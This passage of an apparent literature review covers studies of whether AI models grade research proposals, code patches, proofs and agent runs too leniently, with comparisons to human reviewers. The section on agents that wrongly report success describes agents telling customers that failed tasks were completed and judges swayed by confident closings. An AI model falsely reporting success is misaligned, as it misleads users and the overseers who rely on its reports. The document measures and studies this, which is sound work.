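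Searching the literature did not solve the problem either. It made the grader stricter but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. ScholarEval, a system that retrieves earlier papers and scores each proposed method from 0 to 10, gave nearly every proposal at least 7. With the pass mark at 8, it passed 73.3% of the sound proposals and 65.7% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues count this as a modest improvement because the errors were more evenly balanced. But its sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.2, compared with 0.7 for a model given the standard prompt on the same proposals.

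To test whether the models were reading the methods at all, the researchers took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it does read the methods and catches gross errors. The test covered only GPT-5.4, the least lenient of the 12 models under the standard prompt, and did not include subtler faults such as a missing baseline or test data that leaks into training.

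In a few cases, the models noticed a real flaw and approved the proposal anyway. One unsound proposal described a speech system trained on both sound and video but run on only one of them, partly to save computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan did not measure how much computation the system used, even though efficiency was part of the claim, and still answered "high". Ho and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to familiar benchmarks and well-chosen baselines than to such gaps. They chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often this happens.

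The models were probably not just remembering the papers. Models trained before the 2026 papers appeared had a false-positive rate of 77.5% on proposals from that year. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point.

These results show leniency about methods, which is related to optimism about success but distinct from it, because a sound experiment can show that an idea doesn't work and a badly tested idea may still turn out to work. The collection also contains only projects that somebody finished and thought worth submitting. It leaves out ideas that failed early, which a grader at the proposal stage would most need to catch. The success rate among untested ideas is probably well below 58%, so the same error rates would do more harm there.

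### Ratings of hypotheses and plans

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three model graders with 5,259 scientists. They had 26 models propose hypotheses for research questions taken from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked each preprint's authors to rate five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and received 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The model graders rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions.

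The models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. No grader's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the three qualities. Telling the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

The models in this study were lenient overall as well as poor at telling ideas apart. The scientists' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, and the models' ratings were above the middle. Clustering alone would not show optimism, because a grader that gave every idea a 5 would overrate the weak ideas and underrate the strong ones.

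Some of the gap could come from the scientists, who knew that AI had written the hypotheses and were judging alternatives to their own ideas. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the probability ratings are also opinions.

Bao and colleagues also had two of the models rate the authors' own hypotheses for novelty alongside the AI ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate the two sets side by side, so these scores don't show whether the models' preference for the AI ideas is mistaken.

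*IdeaScientist* (2026) found closer agreement between models and people. Two experts scored 50 proposals written by nine AI systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model graders' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. With only 50 proposals, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.55 could easily be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. It may also be easier to rank proposals from nine different systems than five hypotheses about the same question. Correlation also can't show whether the models are lenient, because adding two points to every score a model gives would leave it unchanged.

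Model graders are also lenient about simpler questions. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) had models expand research ideas into full plans. Each idea came with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plan defines a metric for a certain effect. Two people answered the questions for 30 plans, and a third settled disagreements. Five model graders answered the same questions, and all five wrongly answered "yes" more often than they wrongly answered "no".

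| Grader | Precision | Share of true "yes" answers found | "Yes" answers per human "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 97.0% | 1.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 91.1% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.1% | 87.8% | 1.14 |
| o4-mini | 85.8% | 91.8% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 95.6% | 1.04 |

The last column is the third divided by the second, or roughly how many times a grader said "yes" for each "yes" from the humans. GPT-5-mini said "yes" about a third more often than the humans, and GPT-5 only about 4% more often. The questions are about what the plan contains, so the extra credit reflects lenient reading and involves no forecast of whether the plan will succeed. The results suggest that a better grader can nearly eliminate this leniency when the answer is on the page.

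Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), who built *GUIDE*, a system that advises researchers on their ideas, also observed leniency in off-the-shelf models, which gave mostly positive, very general praise and were rarely neutral or critical. They don't give a rate, so this is weaker evidence than the other studies. They then trained a small model on past conference reviews and tested how well it could rank 1,000 ICLR submissions, of which the conference had accepted 319. Because this test only measures whether the accepted papers ranked near the top, it doesn't show whether the trained model was still too generous.

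### Choosing the better of two ideas

Some researchers have checked models' judgments against experimental results instead of human opinions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods that a single paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. A model read descriptions of both methods, without results, and predicted which had won on more of the benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

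Off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, were right about half the time, even when they could search for earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, it was right 64.4% of the time, more often than human experts.

The scoring was harsh on the untrained models. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A model that changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs and was right on 65% of the rest would score 52%, which looks like chance even though its consistent answers show some skill.

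Published pairs may also contain clues to the winner, since a paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead it to pick that idea. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and it scored 63.6%. This is lower than 77%, but these ideas can't have been in the training data, and some came from an AI system.

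Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained to compare ideas, chose the better one 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5, without such training, did so 61.1% of the time. A version of the trained model that had learned to explain its reasoning chose the better idea 71.4% of the time.

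The main result is only loosely a forecast, because the model could train on ideas from the same years as the test ideas. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas at random within each period. They also built a separate test from papers from 2024 or later in other fields, and report that some of the skill carried over.

These experiments show that models can learn something about which ideas work. Like AUROC, they can't show whether a model is too optimistic, because the model only has to pick the one winner in each pair. Suppose a grader gives one idea a 90% chance of success and another 80%, when the true chances are 20% and 10%. It would pick the better idea and be marked correct, although both estimates are 70 points too high.

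A trained model of this kind could still help decide which of 50 ideas to try first, but not whether any of them is worth trying.

### Forecasting whether an advance will happen

Yes-or-no forecasts about single events can show whether a forecaster leans toward one answer. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a benchmark called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions ask whether a result will appear by a given date. For others, the researchers changed a detail of the real result so that the correct answer is "no".

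The six models answered between 45% and 53% of these questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three leaned towards "no", so the models were not generally optimistic. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced model on SoundnessBench but said "yes" too readily here, which suggests that a model's lean depends on the question as well as on the model.

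However, the CUSP questions may not reveal much about forecasting, because the events in the "no" questions are invented variations on published results rather than experiments that somebody tried and saw fail. In one case, the real finding was that a new type of drug could strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to this and "yes" to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen the painkilling effect. That mistake was about a detail of one paper and reveals little about how the model would judge a project that is likely to fail.

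GPT-5.4 was also right only about half the time on advances published before its training data ended. This suggests that the questions measure more than foresight, since otherwise the model should have done much better on advances its training data could have covered.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models when each advance would appear. All six predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to just over two years. The choice of events could produce this result even if the models were not pessimistic. Every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, so similar projects that took longer or never worked are missing. A forecaster who was right on average about all such projects would still predict dates that were too late for the ones that succeeded early.

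GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time when asked which of four technical approaches had led to an advance. As with the pairs of ideas, the models did better at choosing among options than at predicting whether something would happen at all. On yes-or-no questions about 100 events in AI, people given the same background material as GPT-4o were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model. However, the people answered after the events, and some may have half-remembered them despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

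Asking what an experiment found avoids the "no" answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, but their accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable.

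This is evidence that the models' confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether their predictions are correct. It isn't evidence of optimism, because a wrong prediction of an effect's size, for example, may be too low as easily as too high. It matters for planning research, since a laboratory could not safely skip experiments just because a model predicted the results with high confidence.

### Probabilities of success checked against results

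In none of these studies did a model estimate the probability that each proposal in a set would succeed before all of them were carried out. The nearest equivalent is a mathematics study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. Copies of the model then spent almost three weeks working on them.

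After the researchers removed questions with faulty wording and conjectures that had already been settled, 87 remained. The model had given these an average 61.7% chance of being solved, which would mean about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked by computer.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
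| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The estimates were too high in every band when measured against firm outcomes, so this is directional optimism. They still gave some indication of which conjectures were easier, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the estimates to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many would be solved.

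The researchers' request accounts for much of the size of the error. No estimate could be below 50%, so the model would have been 40 points too optimistic even if it had given every conjecture that minimum. It supplied 100 conjectures because the researchers asked for that many, but there may not have been 100 suitable ones to find. Picking conjectures for their high estimates also favors those whose chances are overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The study would have been more informative if the model had also estimated its chances on conjectures chosen by someone else.

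The model was also forecasting its own success. Khaitan and colleagues note that it often mistook a plausible first step for a whole proof, and a grader with no part in the work might make that mistake less often. Kaddour and colleagues collected similar forecasts before an agent started coding.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a more direct test, using 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what was known when it began, including the drug, the disease and the design. The failures would be real and recorded in a public registry, and the models would be judging other people's projects. The paper predicts that models will overestimate the failed trials' chances of success, but the experiment has not yet been run. A fair version would need trials that finished after the models' training data ended, since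 otherwise a model might remember which drugs had worked.

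## Experiments: models grading finished code and agent runs

Models usually overestimate the chance that an agent's finished work is correct. But the size of the error varies widely, and some model reviewers reject correct code far more often than they approve faulty code. Most of these experiments can check success more reliably than the ones on research proposals, because they use tests, databases and simulators.

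### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt the same 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Other copies of each model estimated the chance that each attempt would pass the hidden tests. Some copies saw only the task and the existing code, some saw part of the agent's run, and some saw the finished patch. They could read and search the code but couldn't run the tests.

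| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Three-quarters of the way through | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% |

The average estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. They also barely distinguished patches that worked from patches that failed, with an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. The AUROC figures are imprecise because so few patches worked. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

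The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing work put its chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful work were below 30%. Both thresholds are equally far from 50%, so unbiased random error should have produced similar shares.

The exception came three-quarters of the way through the run, when Claude Opus 4.5 was 10 points too pessimistic. All three models became less confident as the work went on, but Claude's drop in confidence did not help identify the failures. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, and its estimates had fallen further on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points).

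Copies that saw the finished patch were confident again, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. A copy that saw only the task gave the agent a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not know the setting's exact name. A copy that saw the patch thought the logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. Estimates from before the work had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

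Faulty tests could account for more of the gap in some models than in others. If the 30% of tasks that OpenAI considers broken had all wrongly failed a good patch, Gemini's success rate would rise to 52%, still well below its estimate of 77%, while Claude's would rise to 57%, close to its estimate of 61%. That assumption is extreme, because some of the broken tests are too easy to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. At those rates, Claude's estimate would still be at least 10 points too high.

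### Telling the grader to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewing copies to find edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before estimating its chance of success. This lowered the average estimate to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.5, but roughly doubled the cost per patch.

When estimates are far too high, almost anything that lowers them makes them more accurate on average. The prompt adds information only if it lowers them more for failing patches than for working ones.

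| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount. The other two models seem to have found some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant with so few patches. For example, one failed patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. A standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but a reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out of the reply, and gave it 25%.

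Recalibration worked better than the bug-finding prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's stated probabilities to the actual results. It reduced the expected calibration error of the standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while the prompt reduced it only to 0.30. But Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't help anyone choose between patches. It also has to be refitted when the success rate changes, because a curve fitted to a model that solves 35% of tasks would be far too pessimistic for the models that now solve about 80%.

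The optimism also doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. Those patches may have been better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. GPT's estimate for Gemini's patches was still more than twice Gemini's overall success rate.

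### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through is grading its own work. If the database contains no refund, the statement is a false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes in 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers.

The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. They claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can verify what the agent did, which may prevent false claims. However, there were only 15 false claims in telecom,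 and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

An agent that said it had finished was usually right, though these percentages can make such reports seem less reliable. The agents succeeded in 82% of runs, so false successes made up about 6% of the total, or about 10% in the airline and retail settings.

Advani also studied AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record whether they succeeded. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents had marked 75.8% as successes. This figure can't be compared with the τ²-bench results, because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing. The AppWorld data is useful mainly because the agents' claims needed no interpretation. On τ²-bench, Advani identified claims by searching the closing message for certain phrases, a method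 that agreed with human readers 91.5% of the time.

Other models were poor at catching these false reports. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read τ²-bench transcripts and said whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried several prompts and gave some judges the full task specification, but no judge reached an AUROC above 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones. The best AUROC on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is hard to interpret because every run in the test had failed. The judges there had to work out which agents had claimed success and which had admitted failure, without seeing what the agents had said.

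Confident closing language was part of the problem. Three of the judges were much more likely to accept a failed run as complete if the agent ended with a confident claim than if it admitted failure, with a gap of 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. A small experiment provides stronger evidence. When Advani rewrote such admissions to sound confident, roughly 20–25% of the verdicts changed, even though the runs had still failed. Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges slightly; Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64.

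Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data. Advani reports that, when each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge flagging 10% of its runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is fairer to compare the classifiers' 0.83 with the judge's 0.64.

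More recent models still overestimate their progress. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carry out 100 household tasks in a simulated home. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the agent drop something. Late in the run, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Before starting, they expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts of the final result as they worked, but the forecasts were generally still too high at the end. One agent dropped some bread it was supposed to eat, saw that its hand was empty, and concluded that it had eaten the bread, even though the bread was visible on the floor.

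But the models' confidence was more informative here than in the coding experiment. After each task, the models listed the requirements they had met and gave the probability that the list was exactly right. AUROC for telling correct lists from incorrect ones ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, so a person could use the models' confidence to decide which lists to check first. Recalibration reduced calibration error for all eight models.

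### Combining several judges

Taking a majority vote of several lenient judges may not correct their leniency. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on student programs, and most missed more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of it. The strictest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% on its own but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

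They then tried a minority veto, which rejected a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. A veto works better than a majority vote when wrongful approvals are much more common than wrongful rejections. If each judge catches a quarter of the bad feedback, most bad feedback will get fewer than seven rejections, but it may well get four, and good feedback rarely does.

If the judges had each caught a quarter of the bad feedback and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have caught about 4% of it and the veto about 48%. The veto actually caught 30.9%, and the gap between the two methods was much smaller than predicted, which suggests the judges tended to miss the same errors. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar overlap in forecasts made before any work began. Their three models made the same pass-or-fail forecast on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of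 those shared forecasts were right.

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error across six models was 14.8 percentage points with a majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. Much of the difference arose because about a tenth of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule in effect counted these as rejections. After the researchers repaired most of them, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

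The veto's small error makes it look better at judging individual pieces of feedback than it is. If it graded 1,000 pieces, 75 of them invalid, then at the published rates it would pass 52 of the invalid ones and reject 42 of the valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so its estimate of the share that is valid would be only about one point too high. But only 23 of the 65 pieces it rejected would be invalid. The researchers also chose the four-vote threshold using feedback that people had already checked, so using the method on a new task would require some checked examples first.

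### Reviewers that reject correct code

Some experiments have found the opposite bias. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Without running the programs, the models had to say whether each one met the written requirement. They answered once with only a verdict, once adding an explanation, and once adding both an explanation and a fix for any program they rejected. The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

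| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code passed, verdict only | Buggy code passed, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

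Even when asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o was strict enough to underestimate the success rate of any pool in which more than about 9% of the programs worked. Asking for explanations and fixes made every model in the table stricter. The models were more lenient on QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known bugs. Mistral Small passed 40% of the buggy programs there when asked only for a verdict.

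Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code. In 48% of cases the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14% it invented a requirement. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can have more than one sensible reading and the official solution follows only one.

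These results differ sharply from those for coding agents, perhaps partly because the faulty work was different. Jin and Chen's buggy programs were short and contained a known bug. An agent's failed patch may be spread over several files, and the agent was trying to write correct code, so the faults are probably harder to see. That difference would explain why the reviewers passed so few buggy programs, but not why they rejected so many correct ones. The request format also matters, and the same models might have been less harsh if they had given probabilities instead of verdicts.

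Testing the model's proposed fix can reduce wrongful rejections. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the fix on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the two behaved alike or if the fix broke a working program. On HumanEval, this cut the average rate of wrongful rejection from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which largely determine whether the original program is correct. The method would probably help less in a project with few tests.

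Instructions and reference answers can also make a grader too generous or too strict. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models grade 3,808 tasks in which an agent had to call several software tools in the right order. A program had already scored each answer on four aspects, such as the choice of tools. On hard tasks without a reference answer, the models' agreement with the program's scores was roughly 77–82%, regardless of model size. Grades that are too high or too low by the same amount reduce this measure equally, so it can't show whether the models were too generous or too strict.

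A change to the instructions does give some evidence of leniency. The original prompt made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks improved agreement by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, but by no more than one point for the three strongest. Verma and colleagues conclude that the original prompt led to weak work getting too much credit.

Showing the judges a correct answer helped some of them but made GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate, because they became too harsh on answers that differed from it. On medium and hard tasks from one agent, Gemini's agreement was no lower when Verma and colleagues gave it the reference answer for a different task than when they gave it the right one. This suggests that any reference, relevant or not, made Gemini stricter.

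### Mathematical proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites several early studies, including *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) on olympiad proofs, which found that models grading proofs overrated them and rewarded ones that merely looked rigorous. *RefGrader* (2025) had models mark competition proofs from 0 to 7 in a single pass. The models' marks were related to the human marks but did not predict them accurately.

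Purpose-built graders did better later that year. ProofGrader, from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low, so it had no clear bias in either direction. It still sometimes gave high marks to a solution that followed the structure of the marking scheme but relied on a false claim.

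*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the average marks that another system, ProofAutoGrader, gave 14 models with those given by human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. These correlations show that the system can rank models, but not whether its marks are too high. The paper recommends that people check individual grades.

Off-the-shelf models remained lenient when grading university mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs written by five models and gave the same proofs to seven model judges. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

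| Judge | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the other published rates. GPT-5.2 Pro passed only 6 percentage points more proofs than the experts did, but that gap understates its leniency because most of the proofs were good. If only 10% were good, it would pass about 43% of the proofs at the same error rates, and roughly four in five of those it passed would be bad.

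The direction of the bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, perhaps because the models penalized proofs for not spelling out standard steps that the experts accepted. Changing the marking instructions made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under one set and 0.67 under a stricter one. Models showed almost no preference for proofs written by models from their own family.

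### Patches that pass the tests but not review

Tests can also be too generous, which matters because several of these experiments use them to measure success. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, the evaluation group METR compared test results with project maintainers' decisions on patches that five models wrote for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, an older set of tasks than SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. The gap was 24 points after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human patches that the projects had already accepted.

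Nearly all the disagreement was over patches that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and they found valid work for only one issue. Maintainers objected to some passing patches because they damaged other parts of the code. Small matters of polish don't seem to explain the gap, which was about the same when METR counted any patch that maintainers considered more than 80% ready.

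The agents had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human developer normally would, which put them at a disadvantage in the comparison. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. If success means producing a patch that a maintainer would accept at once, Kaddour and colleagues' graders may have been even more optimistic than the hidden tests showed. The overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro would have the opposite effect, making the graders look more optimistic than they were.

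The newest model in METR's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) warned that the tasks were increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on material from them. METR found that test scores had risen about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' approval. But the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. It is therefore unclear whether the gap between passing tests and passing review was growing.

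## Studies of human graders and forecasters

In the best experiment of this kind, expert reviewers overrated AI-written research ideas even though they didn't know which ideas came from AI. Developers have also overestimated how much AI speeds them up. But people tend to mark work down when they believe AI made it, and most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

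In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 research ideas, 24 from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the same ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models and were meant to take no more than three months.

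Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising ideas. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
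|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The effectiveness scores come closest to a forecast checked against a result. The first reviewers scored how well they expected each method to work, and the later reviewers scored how well it had worked. On average, the first reviewers' scores were almost exactly right for the human ideas and 1.88 points too high for the AI ideas.

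This fall is better evidence of optimism than the low final score because it shows that the reviewers expected more from the AI ideas than they got. The final average of 4.13 shows that the ideas didn't work very well, but reviewers who had predicted 4.13 would have been right.

The AI ideas' scores could also have fallen because the second group of reviewers was stricter or because the people carrying out the ideas did careless work. But either of these would probably have lowered the scores of the human ideas too. Subtracting the change for human ideas from the change for AI ideas removes anything that affected both equally, and still leaves a difference of 1.83 points for effectiveness and 1.35 for the overall score.

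Measuring how far each idea's score fell also makes better use of a small sample, because it removes much of the variation in quality between ideas. That variation was large enough that the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.27 for effectiveness), but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas (p = 0.003).

The AI ideas started with higher scores, and unusually high scores tend to drop on a second rating because some were partly due to chance. This probably explains little of the difference, since nobody picked the ideas for their scores, and AI ideas had also scored higher in the full earlier study. A bigger concern is that people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea, compared with 113 on each human one. However, reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

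Some AI ideas also lost an attractive feature when researchers carried them out. One included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher used a model grader instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

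Most of the fall seems to come from information that only the later reviewers had. The first reviewers had no results, so they often assumed good ones. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The later reviewers knew, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic had done little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. They also objected to unusual metrics, weak baselines, missing analysis and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had hardly mentioned. A careful reader might have caught some of these problems from the proposal alone.

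It is less clear why missing results misled reviewers about the AI ideas but not the human ones. AI ideas may promise more than their methods can deliver, and Si and colleagues found that people were better than AI at planning experiments they had the resources to run. Experts also aren't always generous when results are missing. In Ho and colleagues' study, experts who saw only the plans were harsher than the conference reviewers, who had seen the results.

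The early scores for individual ideas also correlated only weakly with the later scores in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The later scores are still opinions, although the reviewers formed them after seeing results. The study covered one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024, so scores may fall by a different amount for current systems.

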